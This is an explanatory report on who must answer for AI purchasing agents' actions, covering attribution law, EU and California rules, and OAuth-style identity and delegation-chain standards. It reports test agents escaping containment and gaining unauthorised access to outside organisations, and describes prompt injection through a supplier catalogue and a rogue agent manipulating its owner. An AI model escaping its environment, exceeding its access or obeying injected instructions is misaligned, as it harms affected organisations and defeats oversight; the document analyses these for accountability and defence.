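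However, a supplier cannot rely on just any sign of a connection. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), CSX, a railway company, sold scrap railcars to a man whose email address used Recovery Express's domain name. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and CSX sued Recovery Express. The court ruled that an email address shows some association with a company but not what its holder may buy. Otherwise, the court said, a night watchman with a company address could sign the same contracts as the president. An identifier that links an agent to Mara's company has the same weakness if it doesn't show what the agent may do.

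The Model Law on Automated Contracting has the most detailed rules on attribution. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in 2024 as a template for national laws, and it has force only in countries that enact it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who an action is attributed to. If they have not, it is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) recommends looking for the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. All of these factors favour attributing the action to Mara's company rather than the developer.

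Countries can also adopt Article 8, an optional rule on unexpected orders. Under it, the supplier cannot rely on an order if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. Mara's company would probably fail both tests. It could have foreseen repeat orders, and three ordinary orders would not have made the supplier suspicious. The result might be different for an order of 4,000 office chairs if the supplier knew the buyer had twelve employees.

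None of this explains to the supplier why the agent acted. UNCITRAL considered requiring parties to disclose information about their systems, and its discussions mentioned operation logs and malfunctions as examples, but it left such duties to other laws. It also considered guidance on how to establish a party's intent when software acted for it, for instance by looking at how the party had programmed the system, but left that to judges. The supplier can therefore prove whose orders they were and enforce them without being told why the agent placed them.

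### The person affected by a decision

The rival suppliers have the weakest claim to an answer. They have no contract with Mara's company, and a private business does not usually owe outsiders an explanation for buying from someone else. If a city council had placed the orders, the rivals could use freedom-of-information law to request its records. But such laws generally give access only to existing records and do not oblige anyone to write a justification.

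Individuals have stronger rights in the EU when software makes a decision about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved," but only if the decision is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice explained what this right includes. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit too poor. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the customer could not be expected to understand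 them. But it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. If an organisation objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Suppose Mara's company were in the EU and its sub-agent dropped a self-employed joiner from its list of possible suppliers because of his credit record. The GDPR would cover the joiner because he is a person, but it would not cover a rival that is a company. He would have to show that losing the chance of an order affected him significantly and that no person had a real say in the decision. Mara's company would then have to identify the principles "actually applied" by a language model that does not use a fixed scoring formula. The company could run the search again with a better credit record and see whether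 he made the list. That is close to the comparison the court suggested, but one comparison would prove little because a language model may give different results on two identical runs.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs. When a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must also tell those people that the system is being used.

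Article 86 gives the person affected a right to an explanation from the deployer. The right covers decisions based on the output of most systems on that list, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even if a human made the final decision, whereas the GDPR right generally does not. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, and it would not help with the £14,400, because ordinary purchasing is not on the list.

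The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, gave businesses more time to prepare for the high-risk rules.

| Provision | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26, for systems on the main high-risk list (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26, for AI in products under EU safety law (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
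| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 | Apparently the same, but dependent on the deferred rules |
| Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | The same |

It is unclear whether people can yet rely on the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing* describes the new timeline as one for the obligations in Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* adds that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their old dates. On that reading, the right has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, the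 GDPR is a safer basis for a person who wants an explanation. That basis could also change, since White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed amendments to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

### The regulator

A regulator can demand answers without having suffered any harm or signed any contract. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind that powers most agents, to hand over documents and information. It can fine a provider that ignores the request or supplies misleading material. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* notes that the Commission gained these powers days after the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation.

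That case was the break-in at Hugging Face by an agent that OpenAI was testing. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

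On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The investigations could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was "currently assessing the replies". The Commission had not found that either company broke the law.

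The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply. Article 2(8), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it reaches the market or enters service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both his view and that of an unnamed Commission official, who accepted that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase but argued that it can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, which could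 support the official's argument.

On the wording alone, Scannell's argument seems stronger. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use "for its intended purpose", and nobody supplied these agents for the purpose of attacking Hugging Face. The exemption does exclude "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to a planned trial outside the laboratory, not an escape. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers can lose the exemption by publishing their work on platforms such as GitHub. But those researchers would have chosen to publish, whereas neither company chose to release an agent into someone else's systems.

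The Commission may do better to argue that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research, an argument Stanciuc attributes to people familiar with the matter. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that stem from a model's development. That requirement would be odd if the Act did not cover development at all. The companies could reply that the duty begins only when a particular model reaches the market.

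If the exemption holds, the two companies will still face scrutiny elsewhere. Bot Mutiny lists reports that the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from both in October, and that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

An answer to a regulator may also never be made public. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* stresses that a request for information is not a public disclosure of findings. OpenAI could give the Commission a full account of what its agent did, but the organisations affected might never see it, and a fine would not compensate them.

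### The court

A court can have witnesses questioned under oath and order the parties to produce documents. But it uses these powers to decide a claim, and many claims do not depend on why the software behaved as it did.

A small Canadian case shows that a claim can succeed without producing much explanation. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Moffatt bought two flights for about $1,640 and then applied. The airline refused because its actual policy, on another page of the website, did not allow applications after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not give Moffatt the refund.

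Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

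Moffatt never learned why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Air Canada provided no information about what kind of system it was, and Rivers did not need any to find a lack of care, because the airline had failed to explain why customers should trust one page of its website more than another. Air Canada also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that any such evidence would not have helped it and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight. Failing to provide evidence cost the airline money, but nobody made it explain the chatbot's error. The ruling does not bind other courts, and a chatbot that gives advice is simpler than an agent that spends money, but the reasoning about responsibility applies easily to such agents.

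California has put a similar point into law. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to civil claims against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, the defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

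The prohibition in AB 316 is narrow, as the law firm Baker Botts says. A claimant must still prove the ordinary elements of the claim, such as carelessness. The defendant may still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. A defendant can therefore still use much of Matthias's argument about loss of control by presenting it as an argument about foreseeability. If a claimant sues both the company that used an agent and the developer that built it, each can still blame the other. AB 316 also does not require anyone to explain what happened.

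Some rules put more pressure on defendants to disclose their records. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets people injured by defective products claim compensation. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. As with Air Canada, a defendant that doesn't produce evidence leaves the claimant with less to prove. A company can still keep its agent's workings secret if it is willing to lose the case.

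Courts generally have less to find out when claimants have less to prove. To recover its £14,400, the supplier needs to show only that the company ordered and received the goods. There are good reasons to keep questions about the software out of court, since Moffatt, who had no lawyer and was claiming $880, could hardly have paid an expert to examine the chatbot. A defendant can also settle, and the questions usually end once it has paid.

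Liability can still lead to an explanation indirectly, because a company that keeps paying for its agent's mistakes has a reason to find their cause. Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But the company conducts this kind of inquiry internally, and the customer has no right to the result.

Moffatt knew whom to sue because the chatbot was on Air Canada's website. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law can hold a human principal liable for an AI system's actions only if it can tie each action to that person. A rule that attributes an order to "the person who uses the system" is little help to a supplier that cannot find out who that person is. When an order arrives from an unfamiliar agent, the agent's credential may be almost the only evidence the supplier has.

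## What does an agent's credential show about who acted and for whom?

The strength of that evidence depends on how Mara's company gave the agent access. Companies commonly do this in one of four ways, and each would leave a different line in the log of the purchasing system the agent orders through. The table shows a simplified version of each line for the first £4,800 order.

| Arrangement | Log line | What the line hides |
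|---|---|---|
| Mara lends the agent her own login | `10:42 user=mara order=£4,800` | That software placed the order |
| The agent sends a static API key, a fixed code that gives programs access to a service | `10:42 key=7f3a order=£4,800` | Who or what sent the key, and for whom |
| The agent uses a service account that others also use | `10:42 account=purchasing order=£4,800` | Which of the account's users acted, and for whom |
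| The agent has its own identity and authority from Mara | `10:42 agent=buyer-7 for=mara order=£4,800` | Why the agent ordered, and whether Mara would have wanted it to |

An agent that uses Mara's login is impersonating her. It acts under her identity, and the records show only her. If the agent places an order, she cannot show that she did not place it herself. She could also place an order, regret it and unfairly escape responsibility by blaming the agent. Security specialists use the term non-repudiation for evidence strong enough to rule out such denials, and NIST warns that agents running with a user's authority undermine it. This can happen without anyone sharing a password, because people often install agents on their own computers, where the agents run under the user's account. An investigator might still tell the agent from the user by the speed of the clicks, but that would be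 circumstantial evidence.

The company can look up which program it issued an API key to, so the log line may seem to identify the agent. But someone else may have copied the key, and NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Keys also tend to give access to an entire service, so a key for placing orders might let the agent change supplier records too. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, meaning a common practice that causes more trouble than it saves.

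A service account is a kind of machine identity, and when several people or programs share one, its credential alone doesn't show which of them acted. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry group's guide, describes an attacker who tricks an invoice agent into altering supplier records and starting fraudulent payments under a shared account. If Mara's agent shared its account with a stock-control program and two of her colleagues, the auditor would have to work out which of the four made the purchase before asking about the quotes.

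When Mara delegates authority to an agent, it acts under its own identity, so the log can show both Mara and the agent. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers delegation to impersonation for anything beyond simple, tool-like operations.

### One token exchange, step by step

The purchasing system can log both names only if it receives both. OAuth 2.0, a widely used framework, lets a person give software limited access without sharing a password. Mara signs in to her company's authorisation server and approves what the agent may do. The server then issues an access token, a credential that specifies what its holder may do and usually expires soon.

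Suppose the agent holds a token from Mara but needs another one that the purchasing system will accept. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a procedure for this in 2020 as RFC 8693:

1. The agent holds a *subject token*, which identifies Mara as the party whose authority it wants to use.
2. It also holds an *actor token*, which identifies the agent itself.
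3. It sends both to the authorisation server and asks for permission to place orders in the purchasing system.
4. The server checks that both tokens are genuine and current, and that this agent may act for Mara. Her subject token can include a field called "may_act" that names the agent, or the server can apply the company's own rules.
5. The server issues a new token. The agent sends it with the order, and the purchasing system checks it and writes the log line.

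The issued token for Mara's agent might contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "purchasing-system",
  "exp": 1796122020,
  "sub": "mara",
  "act": { "sub": "buyer-7" },
  "scope": "place_orders",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "purchase_order", "currency": "GBP", "max_per_order": 5000 }
  ]
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" the system that should accept it. The "exp" field is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:47 on 1 December 2026. The two fields that matter most for answerability are "sub" (subject), which identifies Mara, and "act" (actor), which identifies the agent. The spending limit is in "authorization_details", a field from a later OAuth extension for more precise permissions. The server signs the whole token, so the purchasing system can detect any change to it.

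If the agent had sent only Mara's subject token, the server would typically have issued a token with "sub" but no "act". This is impersonation again, and the log line would look the same as when Mara lent out her password. A company with a modern token system can therefore still have records that show only the user, either because its tokens lack "act" or because its logs copy only "sub".

The "act" field can also list earlier actors when authority has passed through several agents. Mara's token contains only one, and the sub-agent that found the supplier does not appear in it.

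Kasselman and colleagues still put the user in "sub", but they put the agent in "client_id", which OAuth already uses for the application that requested the token. This is simpler because the agent can get the token without an exchange, but it is also less explicit. A calendar app that Mara operates by hand has a client_id too, so whoever reads the log must find out elsewhere that buyer-7 is an agent that chooses its own steps.

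### How an agent proves which program it is

The exchange is only as reliable as the actor token, so the agent needs a way to prove its identity without a person there to type a password. Software can do this with a workload identity. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2025) defines a workload as "a running instance of software executing for a specific purpose". The IETF's WIMSE group is standardising such identities, partly on the model of the widely used SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). According to API Evangelist, a website about software interfaces, WIMSE covers the software making a request but not the user behind it. A workload identity can help establish that buyer-7 sent an order, but Mara's name has to come from somewhere else, such as the subject token.

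Under SPIFFE, an agent's identifier consists of a trust domain, such as the company, and a path within it, such as purchasing/buyer-7. When the agent starts, the system that issues credentials gathers evidence about it, such as which machine it runs on. If the evidence satisfies the company's rules, the system gives the agent a credential and keeps renewing it while the agent runs. Each credential expires quickly, so a thief would have only a short time to use it.

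But a short time may be enough for a thief. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A key-bound credential instead contains a public key, and the agent signs each request with a matching private key that it keeps. The purchasing system checks the signature with the public key, so a thief who has copied the credential but lacks the private key cannot use it. In one of WIMSE's methods, the signature also covers a digest of the message, a short code that changes if anyone alters the amount. The company then has evidence of which program sent the order and what the order contained.

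An attacker who takes over the agent's machine may still be able to use the private key. Special hardware makes the key harder to copy, but Kasselman and colleagues do not require it. An agent that uses SPIFFE may not have a key-bound credential, because one of SPIFFE's three credential formats is a bearer token. An auditor who is told that the agent "had a SPIFFE identity" should ask which format it used.

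### AIMS and the work at NIST

Most of this technology is older than AI agents. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, a first-person account of how Kasselman and colleagues' draft came about, criticises every new proposal for agent identity for starting from first principles. It says the field had an "assembly gap" because the standards existed but nobody had put them together. The draft treats an agent as a workload and combines SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth into a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). AIMS is a set of functions rather than a product, and a company may spread them across several systems: giving each agent exactly one identifier, issuing its credentials, authenticating it, deciding what it may do, monitoring it and checking its behaviour against policy.

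AIMS forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials. The software around the model keeps them, so hostile text cannot trick the model into revealing them. AIMS also does not treat a click on "approve" in the agent's own window as sufficient authorisation. The agent must obtain a grant from the authorisation server, which might ask Mara to confirm on her phone. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for such requests poorly suits agents that need confirmation halfway through a task.

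AIMS is not yet a standard. Kasselman and five co-authors, who work for companies including OpenAI and Okta, published the latest version of their draft on 6 July 2026. By 9 September the WIMSE group had adopted it and replaced it with a group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, so the details may still change. A company that tells an auditor it "complies with AIMS" would have to say which version it means.

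NIST is working on how organisations can put such standards into practice. In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project that would link agents to specific users, trace the data they take in, and produce a practical guide. The project covers agents inside an enterprise first and leaves those from untrusted outside sources for later. In its 27 August post, NIST drew on public comments on the paper and concluded that existing delegation methods already suit many uses of agents. Consumer services are harder, because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. On 15 September NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The second post in its series on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), followed on 27 October and moved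 from bad practices to design principles.

NIST's initial scope does not cover the supplier, who has to deal with an agent from another company. The token above would not help the supplier, because its "aud" field limits it to the purchasing system of Mara's company. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that businesses can register outside agents in advance, which is secure but slow, or check a signed, time-limited credential with each request. For unknown agents, it recommends cautious defaults such as read-only access, which would let Mara's agent see prices but not place an order. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) proposes a credential that binds an agent's identity to its owner's, so that the supplier could verify that an organisation had approved the agent.

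### One program or one running copy?

Suppose the company runs several copies of Mara's agent at once and closes each when its task is done. If they all use the identifier buyer-7, the log shows three orders from buyer-7, and the auditor cannot tell whether one copy placed all three or three copies placed one each. A single copy probably had a record of its earlier orders and ordered again anyway. Three copies may each have found the stock low without knowing about the others. The company would need a different remedy in each case.

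OAuth's client identifiers have not always distinguished a piece of software from one instance of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that engineers discussed this problem at a recent IETF meeting in San Francisco. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a lasting identity for each agent and a separate identity for each running copy.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an IETF draft from Anthropic, adapts AIMS for platforms that host many agents for each customer. Each agent gets an identifier that the platform never reuses. If it did, an old log entry could lead the auditor to an agent that did not exist when the order went through.

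Even an identifier for a single copy doesn't show what software the copy was running. The company may have updated the agent between two orders, or an attacker may have replaced its language model while the agent kept its valid credentials. For high-stakes agents, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends a signed list of the approved code and model, which the system compares with what the agent has loaded. This check is easiest for a company that runs the model on its own machines. A company that uses a model over the internet largely has to trust the provider about which version it is using.

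### When no user made the request

Mara's agent might also run overnight and order whatever is low, without anyone asking. AIMS allows such an agent to get a token on its own behalf by authenticating with its own credential, without a user taking part. The "sub" field would normally contain buyer-7 instead of Mara, and the log line might read `02:15 agent=buyer-7 for=buyer-7 order=£4,800`.

That line is accurate, though it looks odd. The company could make it look more normal by letting the agent store a token from Mara and use it every night, but the log would then show the agent ordering for Mara at 2.15 a.m., even if she was on holiday or had changed jobs. It would be more honest to let the token show that there was no user, and to keep a separate record of who set the agent up and gave it its standing permissions. Those people can explain their decisions even though none of them asked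 for this order.

An agent with standing permissions can also act for people who lack those permissions. Suppose an intern who is not allowed to buy anything asks the agent to order £4,800 of paper. If the agent uses its own permissions, the order goes through and the log does not mention the intern. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone with less authority has got it to misuse its greater authority. If the agent could use only permissions the intern had delegated, the order would fail, because the intern has no permission to buy. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore wants companies to keep an agent's own permissions separate from those it exercises for someone else.

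### What a valid credential leaves unproved

Suppose Mara's company does all of this well. Each of the three orders arrives with a short-lived, key-bound token that contains both her name and the agent's, and every signature is valid. The auditor can be fairly sure that nobody used a stolen copy of a token and that no order exceeded £5,000.

The auditor still doesn't know whether Mara understood what she granted. The token is evidence that someone signed in as Mara and approved a request. A sign-in method that resists phishing makes it more likely that the person was Mara, but she may not have realised that the limit applied to each order, not to the total. Ni and Liu warn that a rogue agent may manipulate its owner into approving a malicious request, and the owner's signature would still be genuine. Their scheme also allows an automated policy to give the approval, so a valid signature doesn't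 always mean that a person looked at the request.

The token also cannot show that the agent did what Mara intended. She gives the agent a task in ordinary language, such as keeping the storeroom stocked within company policy. Kasselman and colleagues call this the agent's mission, and their draft does not cover how to translate it into permissions. The token above permits orders of up to £5,000 but omits the policy on competing quotes. The company could add a field for the total, but it could not write down everything Mara meant.

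An outsider can also redirect an agent that has valid credentials by hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. This attack is called prompt injection. For example, a supplier's catalogue might contain an instruction for purchasing agents to split large orders into batches below £5,000. If Mara's agent complied, it would sign the orders with its own key and use authority she had really given it. Keeping the credentials away from the language model would not help, because the attacker doesn't need to steal them.

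Narrower permissions can limit the damage. A transaction token, for example, is valid for only one transaction with fixed details, so a thief could not use it for a larger order. But if the agent asked for the token after the catalogue had influenced it, the fixed details would be the ones the attacker wanted. The log would show three orders by buyer-7 for Mara, just as it would if she had wanted all three.

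## Who authorised the action when agents delegate to other agents?

The log entry "buyer-7 for Mara" is less useful if buyer-7 passed the job to another agent. Suppose Mara's agent, buyer-7, now hands each order to scout-2, a sub-agent in the same company, which chooses a supplier and agrees a price with the supplier's agent, seller-4. Seller-4 then charges £4,800 to the company's account through the company's payment system. The delegation chain, meaning the ordered list of parties through which authority passed, runs from Mara to buyer-7 to scout-2 to seller-4.

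### How a token records the chain

IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the RFC 8693 procedure that gave buyer-7 its token, lets a token carry this history by nesting one "act" field inside another. Each agent takes the token it received to the authorisation server and gets a new one for the next party. If the company's server recognised all three agents, the main fields would look like this:

```
buyer-7 calls scout-2:
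{ "sub": "mara", "aud": "scout-2",
  "act": { "sub": "buyer-7" } }

scout-2 calls seller-4:
{ "sub": "mara", "aud": "seller-4",
  "act": { "sub": "scout-2",
           "act": { "sub": "buyer-7" } } }

seller-4 calls the payment system:
{ "sub": "mara", "aud": "payment-system",
  "act": { "sub": "seller-4",
           "act": { "sub": "scout-2",
                    "act": { "sub": "buyer-7" } } } }
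```

The outermost "act" identifies the current agent, and the most deeply nested one identifies the agent that acted first. "sub" identifies Mara throughout. Two companies might each have an agent called scout-2, so a real token may also need to include the issuer of each name.

Under RFC 8693, the payment system must not base its decision on this history. It must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only". If the company banned scout-2 this morning after finding a security fault, the payment system still should not use scout-2's presence in the history as a reason to refuse the charge. The authorisation server would have had to stop the chain earlier by refusing to issue the token.

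An auditor can still read the history afterwards, but the quality of that history depends on the server that wrote it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for building, preserving or validating a chain over several exchanges, so two servers could record the same path differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that existing specifications have no consistent way to classify actors, so the token may not show whether scout-2 is an AI agent, an ordinary program or a person.

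### How authority should narrow

Each party should pass on no more authority than it has, and preferably only what the next step needs. Security engineers call this scope attenuation. In the purchasing example it might work as follows:

| Token holder | Permitted action | Limit | Supplier | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buyer-7 | Place orders | £5,000 per order | Any approved supplier | 10:47 |
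| scout-2 | Place one order for paper | £4,900 | One of three named suppliers | 10:46 |
| seller-4 | Charge for that order | £4,800 | Its own company | 10:45 |

A server can easily check that £4,800 is less than £4,900. Checking the permitted actions is harder, because someone has to decide whether charging for an order counts as part of placing one. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026), a survey of identity systems for agents, says that systems have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions from one step to the next. Without a shared vocabulary, software cannot reliably reject a step that widens the permissions.

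Narrowing would not have prevented the £14,400 total either, because each of the three orders would have had its own chain. Mara would also need to set an overall limit, say £10,000. After two orders, only £400 would be left to pass on, and the third would fail. But a signed token cannot change as the money is spent, so some system has to keep a running total across every chain that starts from Mara.

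### Where the chain breaks

The simplest mistake is for buyer-7 to give scout-2 its own token. If it is a bearer token, scout-2 can use it with the full £5,000 limit, and the log will name buyer-7, so the auditor will wrongly conclude that buyer-7 acted. Binding the token to buyer-7's private key prevents this, unless buyer-7 shares the key too.

Some steps involve no token. Scout-2 might send seller-4 a message in plain English asking for £4,800 of paper, and seller-4 might charge the company with an API key that the company gave the supplier years ago. The payment log would show who charged the account but not who authorised the charge. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. When an agent calls a tool, the call carries no verifiable reference to the consent behind it.

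An intermediary can also alter the history. Scout-2 cannot edit a signed token undetected, but every exchange produces a new token, and the server that signs it controls what it contains. A faulty or compromised server could leave out scout-2 and still produce a valid signature. The auditor would then see Mara and seller-4 but not the agent that chose the supplier, and so would not know where to look for the reason for that choice.

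Because the supplier's agent belongs to another company, Mara's authorisation server may have no record of seller-4, and the supplier's server has no reason to trust a token signed by Mara's company unless the two companies have agreed on this beforehand. Even with an agreement, names can change between the two systems. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) allows the servers on both sides to add, remove or change fields, partly because the same user may have a different identifier in each place. Mara could become "customer-118" in the supplier's records, and the supplier would then need her company's help to say on whose authority its agent acted.

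A sub-agent with a refresh token can keep working after Mara has signed out, because the token lets it obtain new access tokens without going back to her. Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise that the second company's server should not issue refresh tokens, since they could remain valid after a user's session ends or even after her access is withdrawn. As with a stored token used overnight, the log would name Mara, but the auditor could not tell from it whether her authority was still in force.

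Revocation can also come too late. If Mara withdraws her permission at 10:43, seller-4 still has a token that runs until 10:45, and a payment system that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a charge at 10:44. Prasad and colleagues recommend token lifetimes of one to ten minutes, but lifetimes can add up along a chain. Suppose each token lasts ten minutes and each server checks only that the old token has not expired. If every agent waits until the last moment to exchange or use its token, then with three tokens in a row, agents can still act on Mara's authority almost 30 minutes after she withdrew it.

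A server can stop this by never letting a new token outlast the old one. Systems can also ask the issuer whether a token is still valid, or subscribe to warnings. Otsuka and colleagues describe the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, under which the issuer warns other systems as soon as it revokes access. Unless the record includes the time of the revocation, the auditor will conclude that Mara authorised a charge she had tried to stop, and may blame her for it.

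The last failure arises when an agent has two principals. Suppose Mara has told buyer-7 to avoid delivery charges, while the supplier has told seller-4 to add express delivery whenever the customer's limit leaves room for it. Seller-4 adds £300 for delivery, which brings the bill to £4,800. The token has only one "sub" field, which identifies Mara. The log therefore attributes the charge to her, although seller-4 added it on the supplier's instructions, and the auditor can't tell who authorised the £300 or why.

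### Five proposed remedies

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a system of signed tokens. Mara would sign a delegation token that refers to two others, one identifying her and one describing her agent. Anyone who received all three could check that she had authorised this agent, and within what limits. The tokens are good evidence for the first delegation, from Mara to her agent. For later delegations, a supplier would have to accept buyer-7's signature in place of Mara's, and would need rules about when an agent may sign for someone else.

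Transaction tokens work inside a single trust domain, such as one company's systems. In *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), one service in the domain issues them. Every program along the way passes the token on unchanged, with the transaction details fixed in it. Programs must prove who they are separately and may not use the transaction token to do so, unlike when buyer-7 lends out its access token. If a program needs a replacement, the issuing service may narrow the permissions but must not widen them, change the user or replace an expired token.

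The draft also requires a replacement token to preserve the list of programs that requested the earlier tokens, but does not define how. The name in "sub" may also be weaker evidence than it looks. When a transaction starts inside the company, perhaps on a timer, a program can request a token on a user's behalf and support the request with an unsigned statement it wrote itself. If the service's policy allows this, "mara" in the token means only that an approved program named her. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) applies the scheme to AI agents without adding a new type of token.

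Identity chaining works across the boundary between companies, where transaction tokens cannot be used. Scout-2 asks its own company's server for a grant addressed to the supplier's server, which checks the grant and issues its own token. The first server must check that scout-2 is not asking for more than its existing token allows. It can also withhold information the supplier doesn't need. In an example from Schwenkschuster and colleagues, a bank tells a payment company about a customer's $10,000 transaction limit but not that the customer has a premium account. The servers can also leave out the agents that handled the request earlier, which makes auditing harder.

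The actor-chain draft by Prasad and colleagues is designed to make such omissions detectable. It gives each workflow an identifier that stays the same throughout, and lets servers add an agent to the end of the chain but not insert, delete or reorder earlier ones. In its "declared" version, everyone trusts the server to follow these rules. In its "verified" version, each agent also signs a statement that covers the chain it can see, the next recipient and a cryptographic summary of the previous steps. If a server later dropped scout-2, comparing the history with the signed statements would reveal the omission, if someone had kept the statements.

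Companies can choose whether a recipient sees the whole chain, part of it or only the current agent. The draft's example of showing the whole chain is an emergency change to critical infrastructure, and its example of showing only the current agent is a bank's wire payments. The draft does not fully cover branching, so if buyer-7 sent out three sub-agents at once, the auditor would have to use the workflow identifier to join their separate chains. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a lighter addition to existing tokens, a signed receipt for each earlier step.

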